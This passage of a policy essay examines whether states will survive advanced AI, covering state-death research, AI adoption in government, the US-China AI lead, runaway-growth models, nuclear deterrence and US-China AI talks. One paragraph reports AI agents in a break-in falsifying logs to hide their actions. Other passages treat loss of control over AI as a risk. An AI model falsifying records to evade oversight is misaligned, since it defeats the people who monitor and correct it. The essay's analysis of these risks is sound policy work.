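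Knowt's *State Death in the International System*, a set of study notes on Fazal's earlier article of the same title, reports that she then counted 202 states that existed between 1816 and 2003, of which 50 died, 35 of them violently, through conquest or occupation. Dozens of the 202 gained independence only after 1945, so these totals understate the danger to older states. Fazal estimates that about a quarter of all states died violently between 1816 and 1945. In that period, one state disappeared every three years on average, although there were only about a third as many states as today.

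By one estimate, a state's yearly risk of violent death after 1945 was about 6 percent of its earlier level. If 65 states existed at a time before 1945, one died every three years, and seven in ten deaths were violent, then each state had roughly a 30 percent chance of dying violently over a century. At the post-1945 risk, that chance would be about 2 percent.

Fazal (2004), in *State Death in the International System*, also asked which states were in most danger, and found that military and economic power made little difference. States between two rivals were much more likely to die. Each rival feared that the other would seize the state in the middle, and neither could credibly promise to leave it alone, which is the problem of promises that Powell described.

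If the same holds for AI, a country that falls behind can still survive, but one that both great powers want to control may be at risk. Fazal doesn't count states between rivals separated by an ocean as buffers, so the contest between the United States and China creates none. Her reasoning still seems to apply to Taiwan, whose chip factories neither side wants the other to control.

### Why conquest became rare

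Fazal's main explanation is a norm against conquest, a shared standard that states shouldn't take one another's territory by force. Woodrow Wilson promoted the idea after the First World War, and the United States helped write it into the UN Charter in 1945. Americans found it easy to support because they had finished their own expansion and thought stable borders would prevent wars. When Iraq tried to annex Kuwait in 1990, an American-led coalition drove it out.

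Powerful states kept invading others but usually did not change their borders. The Soviet Union installed a friendlier government in Hungary in 1956 without claiming Hungarian land. Half of the states eliminated by force since 1816 were later restored, often because their people kept resisting, and Fazal thinks Ukrainians would keep resisting too.

Altman (2020), in *The Evolution of Territorial Conquest After 1945*, disputes the explanation that a norm protects territory. If it did, small seizures should have become rarer along with large ones. Using a more complete record of conquest attempts, Altman found that seizures of small areas with few people and no garrison had not declined. Governments that make these seizures gamble that the victim won't start a war over so little. Altman concludes that states have become reluctant to start wars but are still willing to take land.

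How AI affects the survival of states depends on which explanation is right. If the norm protects states, they are safe as long as the United States and other powerful countries uphold it. If the losses an invader would suffer protect them, they are safe until those losses become small, and armies of drones might reduce them by sparing the invader's soldiers. Holding a hostile country afterwards would still be hard, though AI surveillance might make it easier.

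### The norm after Ukraine

Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine was the most serious violation of the norm against conquest in decades, because Russia tried to take a whole country. In October 2022 the UN General Assembly rejected Russia's annexation of four Ukrainian regions by 143 votes to five. Fazal argued in *Conquest Is Back* (2025) that the norm was crumbling, and that other powers might be tempted to seize territory if Russia kept Ukrainian land and won recognition for it.

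In *Might Unmakes Right*, the legal scholars Hathaway and Shapiro (2025) trace the ban on conquest to a 1928 treaty that renounced war, and argue that President Trump's threats to use force over territorial claims are undermining the ban. But a Carnegie Endowment (2025) study published that August found the norm against conquest highly resilient, even though states often broke other limits on the use of force.

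Schultz (2025), in *Holding the World Together?*, explains why both judgements could be partly right. Among pairs of neighbouring states, 80 percent have either never had a territorial dispute or settled their last one at least twenty years ago. Only 7 percent, or 24 pairs, have an active dispute that has involved military force or threats of it in the past twenty years. Settled borders tend to stay settled because trade, policing and taxation come to depend on them. No settled border in Latin America was disputed again during the Second World War. Schultz thinks that existing disputes could escalate but that widespread challenges to settled borders are the least likely outcome.

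Events in 2026 fit the distinction between a state keeping its borders and keeping its independence. In January American forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, and flew him to New York to face trial. His vice president took over, and Venezuela's borders did not change. That month Trump also dropped a threat to put tariffs on European countries that opposed an American takeover of Greenland. The norm against conquest could survive many operations like the one in Venezuela, but it would do little to protect a government that a great power could remove overnight.

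### Survival without government

A country can also keep its borders and lose most of its ability to govern. In *Quasi-States* (1990), the political scientist Robert Jackson distinguished negative sovereignty, the legal right to be free from outside interference, from positive sovereignty, the ability to govern and provide for a population. Many former colonies received negative sovereignty at independence without having much positive sovereignty. Jackson called them quasi-states and thought international recognition kept them in existence.

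Somaliland shows how far effective government and international recognition can diverge. It declared independence from Somalia in 1991 and has since run its own police, currency and elections, but for more than thirty years no UN member recognised it. Somalia kept its UN seat despite its collapse.

Recognition can even make governments worse. Fazal describes how Mobutu Sese Seko, the dictator of Zaire, could concentrate on enriching himself partly because his neighbours were unlikely to take his territory, so he didn't need a strong army. The decline in state deaths since 1945 therefore partly reflects a rule that preserves states even when their governments have failed.

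Lemke, in *How States Die*, counts a state as dead when it stops governing, which makes state death far more common. Even on this definition, strong states did not live longer than weak ones. Gleditsch, in a review of the book, notes that Lemke also includes cases in which rebels who hold territory replace a government. That seems too broad for judging adaptation, since a rebellion may leave a country governed no better or worse than before.

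Jackson's quasi-states were mostly poor, but AI could produce rich ones. Foreign companies would run the systems that collected taxes and paid benefits, yet the ministries would work well and citizens might notice no difference. People who expect states to adapt therefore need evidence about how governments are changing, which a stable number of UN members doesn't provide.

### Why institutions may have time

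In *AI as Normal Technology*, Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) make the case for gradual change. By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which changed almost everything, but over decades and under human control. They offer this as a description of AI today, a prediction about the foreseeable future and advice on how to treat it.

Their prediction depends on distinguishing the stages by which a technology spreads. Researchers first invent a method, such as the large language model. Companies then turn it into products, such as a coding assistant. People begin to use the products, and much later organisations rearrange their work around them. For example, factory owners gained little from replacing a steam engine with one large electric motor. They gained much more when they rebuilt their factories around many small motors, roughly forty years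 after the first power stations.

In areas where mistakes can do serious harm, such as medicine and public administration, Narayanan and Kapoor expect adoption to lag decades behind what AI can do. Safety rules, legal liability and the need for staff to learn all slow adoption. If they are right, parliaments and ministries would have time to adjust. But their essay explicitly leaves out military AI, where great-power rivalry is most intense.

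They have since clarified the argument. When OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed many users in August 2025, some readers took this as support for the essay. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, published that September, Narayanan and Kapoor replied that one product shouldn't change anybody's view of where AI is going. In November 2025 they and the forecasters behind *AI 2027*, a scenario in which superintelligence arrives within a few years, published a list of points they agreed on, including that an AI able to do nearly everything people can do would not be a normal technology if it arrived and came into wide use soon. Their disagreement is therefore largely about timing.

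They have also looked for better ways to measure what holds adoption back. Harvard's Berkman Klein Center (2026) describes a paper in which they and their colleagues recommend measuring an AI agent's reliability separately from its accuracy, because reliability has lagged. Suppose an agent decides 95 percent of benefit claims correctly. If its mistakes always involve the same kind of claim, staff can handle those claims themselves. If it decides the same claim differently on different days, staff have to check every claim, and the office saves little.

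### Whether bureaucracy will still matter

Another reason to expect continuity is that AI may create more work for governments. In *Bureaucracy and the Future of Global AI Competition*, an essay for Perry World House, McBride (2025) argues that AI will make societies more complex and that only capable administrations will be able to manage that complexity. On this view, countries that rebuild their ministries around AI will gain influence because others will copy or buy their systems.

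McBride considers the United States the leader in AI models but thinks it lacks a clear idea of what an AI-enabled administration should look like. China already runs an effective digital government and exports parts of it. The European Union has common standards for digital identity and data exchange, and India has developed cheap, open software that other developing countries use. In one of McBride's scenarios, the United States and Europe invest too little and China builds the digital infrastructure of most governments. Those governments would work well but be less independent.

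The essay makes a good case that administration will matter, but it is less useful for judging whether human officials will matter, because an agency run by AI agents under a few political appointees is still a bureaucracy.

### What governments have adopted so far

The US government's reported use of AI has grown quickly from a low base. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, counted 571 uses of AI at 11 agencies in 2023 and 1,110 in 2024. Uses of generative AI, which produces text or images, rose from 32 to 282. A tool that summarises meetings counts the same as one that helps decide claims, so the totals are a poor measure of how much work has changed.

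British trials suggest that access to AI doesn't necessarily change the work much. In late 2024, 20,000 civil servants tried Microsoft's Copilot assistant and reported saving an average of 26 minutes a day. But an evaluation at the Department for Business and Trade found no evidence that the time its staff saved had made them more productive. Old equipment is another obstacle, and Parliament's Public Accounts Committee reported in 2025 that about 28 percent of central government's computer systems were outdated.

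Armed forces have moved faster. In December 2025 the Pentagon opened a website offering commercial AI models to about three million military and civilian staff. It also kept using Claude against Iran during its dispute with Anthropic. The delays that Narayanan and Kapoor describe seem to shrink when commanders fear an enemy will adopt a technology first.

### Faster models and slower offices

*AI as Normal Technology* appeared in April 2025, and AI has improved very quickly since. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 reply, suggests that the essay is popular mainly because people want it to be true, and argues that it underestimates the changes that superintelligent AI may bring. In 2026, unreleased models found weaknesses in encryption, which supports the reply's argument. Few people could have found these weaknesses, and no earlier general-purpose technology could have.

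Narayanan and Kapoor can fairly reply that discovering something is different from using it. In a presentation on the essay, Narayanan stresses the big gap between AI models and useful products, and says that testing a model doesn't show whether a product built on it will help anyone. A model that could process every tax return in a country would still need access to the records, legal authority to decide, and somebody to hear appeals. The evidence from civilian ministries mostly supports Narayanan and Kapoor, but it is a year or two old, and AI agents that can rewrite outdated software might remove some of the obstacles that have slowed adoption.

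The reply is less reassuring about governments' enemies. Criminals can use a new model without waiting for a procurement contract or a change in the law. The American plan for moving federal agencies to newer encryption had aimed to finish by 2035, and in December 2026 the government urged organisations to hurry. Slow adoption protects officials' jobs from AI but leaves their files exposed to attackers who adopt it sooner.

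Governments can move quickly when they see the danger in time. Ukrainian law used to require the state to keep important records on servers inside the country. In February 2022, a week before the invasion, parliament allowed ministries to store them abroad, and officials began copying tax, property and other registers to data centres run by Amazon and Microsoft. Russian missiles hit a government data centre early in the war, but the state kept its records and went on governing, though it became more dependent on two American companies.

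## Does a lead in AI become lasting dominance?

The view that states will adapt assumes that they have enough time, and that no country gets so far ahead that adapting stops helping. To dominate the rest, a country would have to keep its lead in AI and turn it into wealth or military power that others couldn't match. If both happened, few states would remain independent. If rivals kept catching up within months, or if better AI proved hard to turn into power, most of today's states would probably survive.

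### How long the lead is

Estimates made during 2026 put open-weight or Chinese models about two to eight months behind the best American ones. The low figure comes from Sebastian Raschka, an engineer who measures the time between each open-weight model's release and that of the earliest closed model that scored as well. Head Topics' *中国企業主導のオープンソースAI、プロプライエタリ型と性能差は？* (2026), a Japanese summary of these results, gives a lag of 64 days for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro and two to six months for most of the others. But a model's lag is smallest on its release day. By December 3, Kimi K3.1 Pro was still the best open-weight model, and its lag had grown to 93 days.

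The high figure comes from CAISI (2026), which tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April and put it about eight months behind. Britain's AI Security Institute found that V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 did about as well on a set of hacking tasks as closed models from four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025, the institute had put the gap at six to ten months (quoted in Clark 2026, *Import AI 465*). The gap may since have stopped narrowing. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, used Epoch AI's hacking index and put the newer GLM-5.3 at the wide end of the institute's four-to-seven-month range.

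Gaps in benchmark scores are a less reliable measure of a lead in AI than gaps in months. The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026) cited a Bloomberg Intelligence calculation that the best Chinese model trailed by only 3 percent on the LiveBench test in September, down from 15 percent earlier in the year. Two months later, the gap on Artificial Analysis's index was 28 percent. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) explains that every benchmark reflects the time in which it was made. A shrinking gap on one benchmark may mean only that the test has become too easy.

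The difference in capability can also grow while the lag in months shrinks. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Kimi K3*, guessed that Kimi K3 was about six months behind, a shorter lag than earlier Chinese models had, but added that the months are "denser now". Suppose capability, on some fixed scale, used to triple every year and now grows tenfold every year. An eight-month lag would then have made the leader 2.1 times as capable as the follower, while a five-month lag now would make it 2.6 times as capable.

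Comparisons of public models also leave out the strongest systems. When CAISI tested how well models turn software flaws into working attacks, GLM-5.2 scored 21 percent and the best public American model scored 41 percent. Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which the company had shared with only selected organisations, scored 57 percent. Anthropic itself expected others to match Mythos within six to 18 months, according to Ferguson's Hoover Institution working paper, *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security* (2026).

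On Epoch AI's index, Chinese models have stayed between four and 14 months behind American ones since 2023. The American lead has not grown from year to year, as it would if it were self-reinforcing, but China hasn't caught up either. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* describes a CAISI chart of hacking skills on which both countries' lines have climbed since early 2025 without meeting. Chinese developers have matched each American advance within about a year, but by then American companies had made another.

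### What closes the gap and what widens it

Followers have an easier task because they can copy. Chinese developers can train on an American model's outputs, and sometimes a hint is enough. When OpenAI announced o1 in September 2024, it published a graph showing that the model did better the longer it worked on a problem. Competitors learned from this which approach worked, and DeepSeek released a comparable model four months later.

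Secrets also leak. In January 2026 a San Francisco jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing files about the company's AI supercomputers while planning a business in China. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, four years after the United States. The bomb followed an American design that Klaus Fuchs, a physicist on the American project, had passed to Soviet intelligence.

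Followers also face obstacles. Leading American companies hide much of their models' step-by-step reasoning, which would be especially useful for training a rival model, and Anthropic strengthened its defences against distillation in October. Tom's Hardware reports that Z.ai has delayed releases for lack of chips since Washington restricted the renting of Nvidia chips elsewhere in Asia this autumn. Huawei's next AI chip will do about 2 quadrillion low-precision calculations a second, against 35 to 50 quadrillion for Nvidia's Rubin, so Huawei would need roughly 20 chips to match one Rubin.

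Automated research could widen the gap much more, because a company with better AI would also have better researchers. Its secrets might also leak less. A commenter on *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that once AI systems do the research, few or no people will know the important secrets, and spies won't be able to get hired as researchers. This seems right about human spies. Hackers could still steal the model itself, though the commenter expects the leader's AI to make that much harder too.

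### When a head start feeds on itself

*Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), a study for the research organisation RAND, models when a temporary lead in AI becomes permanent. It tracks the leading bloc's advantage over its rival in the quality of its AI, how widely it uses AI, and its hardware. Each advantage shrinks as the rival copies and invests. But better AI is worth using more widely, and wider use produces experience that improves the AI.

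Let *f* be the rate at which the lead in quality fades each year and *g* the rate for the lead in use. Let *a* measure how strongly wider use improves quality, and *b* how strongly better quality widens use. As long as neither side runs short of hardware, the lead grows when:

*a* × *b* > *f* × *g*

In one of Sytsma's examples, both leads fade at a rate of 0.25 and the feedbacks are weak, at 0.05 and 0.1. The product of the feedbacks, 0.005, is smaller than the product of the fade rates, 0.0625, so the follower catches up. In another example, both leads fade at 0.2 but each feedback is 0.9. The products are then 0.81 and 0.04, and a six-month head start grows into an enormous gap even though the AI never improves itself. If AI can improve itself, a lead in quality can grow without wider use.

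Sytsma ran thousands of simulations with randomly chosen settings. The follower caught up in about a fifth of them. In 39 to 62 percent, depending on the conditions, the leader became at least 100 times as rich as the follower within 20 years, and 96 percent of these cases involved AI that improved itself.

These percentages depend on the range of settings Sytsma allowed, so they aren't probabilities. The number for self-improvement could fall anywhere from −0.30 to 0.50, and a positive value meant that the lead reinforced itself, so about five draws in eight assumed a self-reinforcing lead. The upper limit assumes that a quarter of the leader's faster progress in software would survive copying by rivals. People disagree about how much would survive, and nobody has measured it.

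In Sytsma's simulations, the follower caught up about as often after a 24-month head start as after a three-month one, which suggests that the strength of the feedbacks matters more than the size of the first lead. Sytsma also let the follower cut off chips and other supplies once the leader was five times as rich. The strongest form of this response prevented a hundredfold gap in 93 percent of cases without self-improving AI, but in only 12 percent with it. A government that waited for proof of a widening economic gap would therefore often act too late.

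### Turning better AI into power

Qian asked people in Washington how far ahead of China the United States needs to be, and nobody had a clear answer. One reason is that nobody knows how much power a given lead would bring. Jacob Stokes's *Superpowers and AGI* (CNAS, 2026) addresses this problem. It assumes that AGI exists or soon will, and considers how AGI would affect the rivalry between the two countries.

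Stokes concludes that building AGI first would not automatically make either country dominant. The country would have to apply AGI to particular valuable tasks, which sometimes might not work at all, and AGI would have to do them more cheaply than the alternatives. Stokes identifies five mechanisms by which AGI could change the balance of power: faster economic growth, influence over the information people receive, new military capabilities, large-scale loss of control over AI, and the political effects of these changes. A country could also lose power through some of them.

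The war between the United States and Iran in 2026 gives some evidence on the military mechanism. The American command's AI system, which included Claude, helped it strike 13,000 targets in 38 days, and in an earlier test 20 people using the system had worked as fast as a staff of 2,000, according to oiip. Ferguson notes that Iran still closed the Strait of Hormuz, mostly with threats, a few drone strikes and mines. The faster targeting also used up American stocks of some weapons that will take many months to replace. Much better AI might find a way to counter mines and drones, but a country would still have to build the ships and missiles.

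Influence over information may go to the country whose models people use most, even if another country has better ones. Cloutier and colleagues report that by August the American company Fireworks, which runs open-weight models for its customers, was processing 40 trillion tokens (pieces of text) a day, about twice what OpenAI's service for developers had handled in March. Many of the best open-weight models are Chinese.

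The remaining mechanisms could weaken the leading country. RAND (2026) argues that a state's net gain from AI depends on how much harm accidents, misuse and social disruption do, so the country that adopts AI fastest may not gain the most. Political resistance is already slowing the United States. Ferguson cites a count of at least 48 data-centre projects, worth $156 billion, that local opponents blocked or delayed in 2025.

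Stokes also thinks a lead in AGI could be hard to recognise, because AGI may not arrive at one observable moment. He recommends that Washington prepare to reverse engineer or steal AGI if China gets it first, which makes sense only if the country in second place would have time to catch up.

The closest precedent is the American monopoly on the atomic bomb from 1945 to 1949, and it did not produce dominance. In 1948 communists took power in Czechoslovakia with Soviet backing, and the Soviet Union blockaded West Berlin. But the United States had only a few dozen bombs and was reluctant to use them. A monopoly on AGI would be different, because its owner could run as many copies as its chips allowed and use them every day.

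### Chips, power stations and Taiwan

The number of chips and the electricity to run them limit what either country can do with AI. Ferguson's list of constraints also includes lithography machines, skilled electricians, investors' money and public opposition.

China is short of advanced chips but ahead in generating electricity, building data centres quickly and refining rare earths. The United States has the chips but needs more power stations, which in practice means burning more natural gas. Its companies also have to keep investors willing to fund them. Ferguson cites forecasts of up to $9 trillion in spending over five years. A 10 percent return would take $900 billion of profit a year, which Ferguson estimates would require $2.7 trillion of revenue. He calls this ambitious.

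Anthropic has predicted that America could have about 11 times as much compute as China if it tightened its export controls. Ferguson treats this forecast as an advantage that the United States already has, but on Epoch AI's figures for chips installed since 2022, the American advantage is about sevenfold.

Much of that advantage depends on factories in Taiwan. Ferguson thinks China could gain control of them without invading, for example by claiming the right to collect customs duties on Taiwan's imports and leaving Washington to decide whether to fight over it. He doubts the old threat that the factories would stop working after a Chinese takeover, because losing them would hurt the United States so much. China could not easily run the factories without foreign parts and engineers, but it doesn't need to run them to reduce the American lead. A long stoppage would hurt both countries and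 leave the United States with less to gain from its better designs.

These limits make a sudden, complete victory less likely, but the leader could still win more slowly, because its AI could design better chips and power stations and direct the people who build them.

### Outgrowing everyone else

A country might come to dominate the world economy without threatening anyone. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, or a third as much as all other countries combined. To reach 90 percent, it would have to produce nine times as much as the others combined, so its output relative to theirs would have to grow 27-fold.

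If the American economy grew by 20 percent a year and the others by 3 percent, the ratio of its size to theirs would rise by a factor of 1.20 ÷ 1.03, or about 1.165, each year. It would rise 27-fold in about 22 years. If the American economy doubled every year, the same rise would take about five years.

| Leader's yearly growth | Growth elsewhere | Years to reach half of world output | Years to reach 90% |
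|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3% | 57 | 171 |
| 10% | 3% | 17 | 50 |
| 20% | 3% | 7 | 22 |
| 100% | 3% | 1.7 | 5 |
| 100% | 50% | 3.8 | 11.5 |

There is very little evidence for growth this fast. Income per head in the richest countries has risen by about 2 percent a year since 1900, according to Coefficient Giving's *Could advanced AI drive explosive economic growth?*. China grew by almost 10 percent a year for three decades, but it could copy technology from richer countries. The American economy grew by 17 to 19 percent a year from 1941 to 1943, when the government put idle workers and factories to work on war production, but it couldn't have kept this up for 22 years. Guyana's economy grew by more than 60 percent in 2022 because of newly discovered oil, but fewer than a million people live there.

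The case for faster growth is theoretical. An economy can usually build more machines but can't quickly produce more workers, so each extra machine adds less output. If AI and robots could do all the work, the economy could use its output to build more of them, which would produce still more output. Most economists still don't expect a large acceleration. Some tasks may resist automation and slow the rest of the economy, and new ideas may keep getting harder to find. Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) considered these objections and judged growth of more than 30 percent a year by 2100 plausible but far from certain.

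Even very fast growth would not bring lasting dominance if others soon followed. Suppose the American economy began doubling every year and the rest of the world did the same seven months later. In those seven months the American share of the world economy would rise from 25 to 33 percent, and then stop rising. A two-year head start would take it to 56 percent. To reach 90 percent, the United States would need to be the only fast-growing economy for five years.

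Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), by the researcher Tom Davidson, explains how a shorter head start might still be enough. If growth itself keeps speeding up, a larger economy grows faster than a smaller one. Davidson's formula for an economy of starting size *Y*₀ after *t* years is:

*Y* = *Y*₀ / (1 − *kY*₀*t*)

The constant *k* sets the pace of growth. Suppose one bloc has 60 percent of world output and starts by growing 10 percent a year. The other bloc, with the remaining 40 percent, then starts at 6.7 percent a year. After five years the larger bloc is twice the size of the smaller one, and after nine years it is six times the size. At ten years the formula gives an infinite economy, so it can only apply before physical limits constrain growth.

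Trade weakens the argument, because countries that trade with each other grow as one large economy. A United States with 25 percent of world output would fall behind a trading bloc of everyone else with 75 percent. Davidson concludes that a country would first need more than half of world output. He thinks AI could raise the United States to about 70 percent, based on Britain, whose share he says rose eightfold in the industrial revolution. That seems high, because estimates by the economic historian Angus Maddison put Britain at about 3 percent of world output in 1700 and 9 percent in 1870. A similar rise would bring the United States to just over half. But the United States and its allies together already produce more than half, so an alliance is better placed than any single country to outgrow the rest.

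A country that stopped trading would also lose goods it can't make itself, such as Dutch lithography machines. Davidson thinks it might accept a large temporary loss, or threaten to stop trading to get better terms.

Davidson finds the objection about copying the hardest to answer. Most of the world's factories and workers are outside the United States, so American AI companies would earn the most by selling to foreign manufacturers. An American system might teach a German factory to build advanced robots, which would then be in Germany. To prevent this, Washington would have to block some of its own companies' most profitable sales, and Chinese companies might take the customers instead. He thinks Washington would be most likely to do this if the United States and its allies tried to exclude authoritarian countries, or if a small group had seized power in Washington.

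He also suggests that allies might hesitate to try to outgrow others together. If 51 of 100 equal partners outgrew the other 49, 26 of the 51 could later do the same to the remaining 25. A shared ideology could hold the group together, and a single country could rely on its government to prevent a split.

Davidson also thinks the leading country could make its advantage permanent by claiming resources in space. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth, and a country that collected most of the rest could stay ahead even after others had learned everything it knew. This is the most speculative step in the argument, and it depends on space industry at a scale nobody has started to build.

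### Whether nuclear weapons would protect a state that fell behind

Nine states have nuclear weapons, and each could in principle deter an attack by a country with far better AI. The weapons don't have to be modern, because a few that survive an attack can destroy several cities. Suppose a state has 100 warheads and the attacker has a 99 percent chance of destroying each one. If the outcomes are independent, the probability of destroying all 100 is only 37 percent. For a state with 600 warheads, about as many as the research institute SIPRI estimated China had in 2025, it is about one in 400. The attacker also couldn't rehearse the whole operation, so its leaders would have to rely on a plan that had never been fully tested.

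But the warheads' chances of survival might not be independent. Better AI could find a general way to track submarines or mobile missile launchers, or break into the network that carries the order to fire, and most of the warheads would then be destroyed or disabled at once. It could also help build missile defences to stop the few that were left. If a single breakthrough had a 90 percent chance of disabling the whole arsenal, owning more warheads of the same kind would add little protection. The state could respond by spreading its weapons among submarines, trucks and aircraft, and by keeping its command network simple and offline. This costs far less than matching the leader's AI, but the state would have to do it before it knew what the leader could do.

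Mutual uncertainty probably favours the weaker side. If the leader attacked and had misjudged, it would lose cities, whereas it could usually wait and gain more from its lead without attacking. That holds as long as the leader doesn't fear being attacked, or fear its rival catching up, which is the motive for preventive war.

Nuclear weapons are much less useful against a country that doesn't invade. They can't stop it from growing faster, refusing to sell chips or winning over a nuclear state's trading partners. Few people would believe a threat to start a nuclear war over an export ban. North Korea has deterred invasion but remained one of the world's poorest countries. The Soviet Union had tens of thousands of warheads in 1991 and broke up anyway, after falling behind economically and losing the loyalty of many of its people.

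A nuclear state that fell far behind might therefore keep its territory and government but have less and less influence abroad. Most other states would be worse off, because they have no nuclear weapons and would depend on a protector whose position might be weakening.

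## Can the great powers limit their competition?

Nuclear weapons can deter an invasion, but they do nothing to slow an AI race in which a nuclear state might fall behind. The United States and China could slow it only by acting together, and a settlement between them would affect all five forecasts. Governments with less to fear would have less reason to build up their power through AI or to hurry in replacing soldiers and officials. American companies could no longer cite competition with China as an argument against regulation. South Korea might not have to side with the country it expects to win, and ministries that are slow to change would have more time to adapt.

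Proposals for limiting the competition differ mainly in how much the two governments must trust each other. Deterrence requires almost no trust, while a treaty requires either trust or good inspections. Under a third proposal, each government would only have to make its own country harder to hurt.

### Threatening to stop a rival

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) expect great powers to sabotage any rival's attempt to reach superintelligence alone. Dan Hendrycks runs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google and Alexandr Wang is now Meta's chief AI officer. They reason that a rival that succeeded could dominate everyone else, and one that lost control of its AI would endanger everyone, so other governments have a reason to intervene. Since each government can foresee this sabotage, none should dare to make the attempt. They call this Mutual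 Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction.

They also suggest making this standoff safer by building large data centres away from cities, making clear in advance how each side would respond to a provocation, and allowing inspections. Governments would also track advanced chips much as they track enriched uranium, to keep the chips from terrorists.

The nuclear comparison is weaker than the name implies. Nuclear deterrence rested on each side's ability to retaliate after an attack, so neither could gain by striking first. Mazarr objects that the AI version instead relies on a constant threat to strike first. That threat is also meant to prevent something harder to recognize than a nuclear attack, since Mazarr expects superintelligence to emerge through many small steps, at different times in different fields.

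Defenders can reply that vague thresholds have worked before, since NATO never specified which Soviet move in Europe would bring a nuclear response. But NATO could see an army crossing a border, whereas a government watching a rival's AI laboratories might have to judge whether one more improvement had crossed the threshold.

Mazarr also doubts that either country could stop the other's AI programme without using nuclear weapons, since it would have to disable hundreds of sites. A country that reached superintelligence before its rival attacked could probably block the attack, so the threat of attack might encourage both countries to hurry and hide their work.

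Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* splits the deterrence argument into claims that can be judged separately. For deterrence to work, a government must feel threatened and be willing to sabotage its rival, and the rival must then give up. After Israel destroyed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, Iraq instead began a larger and more secret programme to enrich uranium.

Fear of sabotage may still discourage a government from announcing a bid for dominance, but it hasn't visibly slowed the United States. After meeting Xi Jinping in September 2026, President Trump said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*.

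### Talks between Washington and Beijing

American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people, not AI, would control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Biden's national security adviser said neither country had been about to give AI that control, according to Bloomberg's *Biden, Xi Agree They Won’t Give AI Control Over Nuclear Weapons* (2024). The agreement therefore required little change from either country. Official talks on AI safety then lapsed for about two years.

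Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May 2026 and both spoke of "strategic stability". Liu's *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing* compares the two governments' accounts and finds that they meant different things by the phrase. The White House presented a set of business deals, and Beijing a doctrine for the whole relationship.

In September Xi went to Washington, and this time the two governments gave similar accounts of what they had agreed on AI. The White House fact sheet announced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of what Trump prefers to call "super intelligence", and a channel for reporting incidents. Mint's *US, China set up AI dialogue* reports that China's foreign ministry announced the same two things. But Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that nobody had said what would count as an incident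 or what each side would have to tell the other.

In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thought a likely trigger for using the channel would be an AI agent breaking into websites in either country. The Hugging Face break-in in July involved nearly 700 agents, which tried to hide their actions by falsifying logs. Before either government could report such a case, it would need a law or rule requiring its companies to report to it. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, also quoted by VOA, expected the two sides to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shut down a hospital.

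A hotline between rivals can prevent misunderstandings without slowing an arms race. Washington and Moscow set one up in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, but the Soviet nuclear arsenal grew roughly tenfold by 1986. The two countries did not limit their long-range missiles until 1972.

Each side also has a reason to distrust talks that go further. Trump said in September that the United States led by at least a year, more than most measurements suggest, and saw no point in opening up its work. Thorbecke (2026), in *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China*, reports that a social media account affiliated with Chinese state television warned that safety talks could be another attempt to contain China.

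### Two accounts of Shenzhen

The next meeting took place on November 19, during a summit of Asian and Pacific governments in Shenzhen. Three days earlier Washington had tightened its chip controls again, this time requiring licences for advanced chips sent to data centres in Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil. US-based companies were exempt. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures.

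China's official account had one line on AI, which called on both countries to communicate, prevent security risks and keep AI "always under human control", according to *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026). Trump said that he and Xi had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details. The next day, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that the two leaders had agreed that no major military operation should begin without a person involved, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

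VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that the agreement Bessent described appeared in no written statement after the talks. The Chinese line covers all AI but contains no specific commitments. Bessent's version is more specific, but it covers only military operations and rests on his word. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how it would check the other's compliance. Neither has explained which operations count as major.

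Even a strict reading might change little. In the war with Iran, American forces struck a target about every four minutes. If a president had ordered that war and let software choose every target, a person would still have been involved in launching it.

Domestic politics may make any promise short-lived. Trump told Xi that the two countries would get along while both men stayed in power, according to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*. But the Democrats had just won both houses of Congress, and members of Trump's cabinet were openly quarrelling over chip sales. An economist told CNA that Chinese officials didn't know who in Washington they could talk to.

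Chinese companies have meanwhile become more cautious without a treaty. Thorbecke cites an analysis of 857 model releases between 2021 and mid-September 2026, only 3.6 percent of which came with a safety report from the developer. Since then, Tencent has published an 81-page report on its Hy4 model, including outside tests of its most serious risks, and Moonshot has reduced the hacking abilities of Kimi K3.1 Pro. In September, the Chinese government added loss of control to its official list of AI risks. Thorbecke's explanation is that the Communist Party does not want machines to threaten its grip on power. If so, both countries may restrict the most dangerous abilities for their own reasons while still competing over everything else.

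### Paris, Manchester and the United Nations

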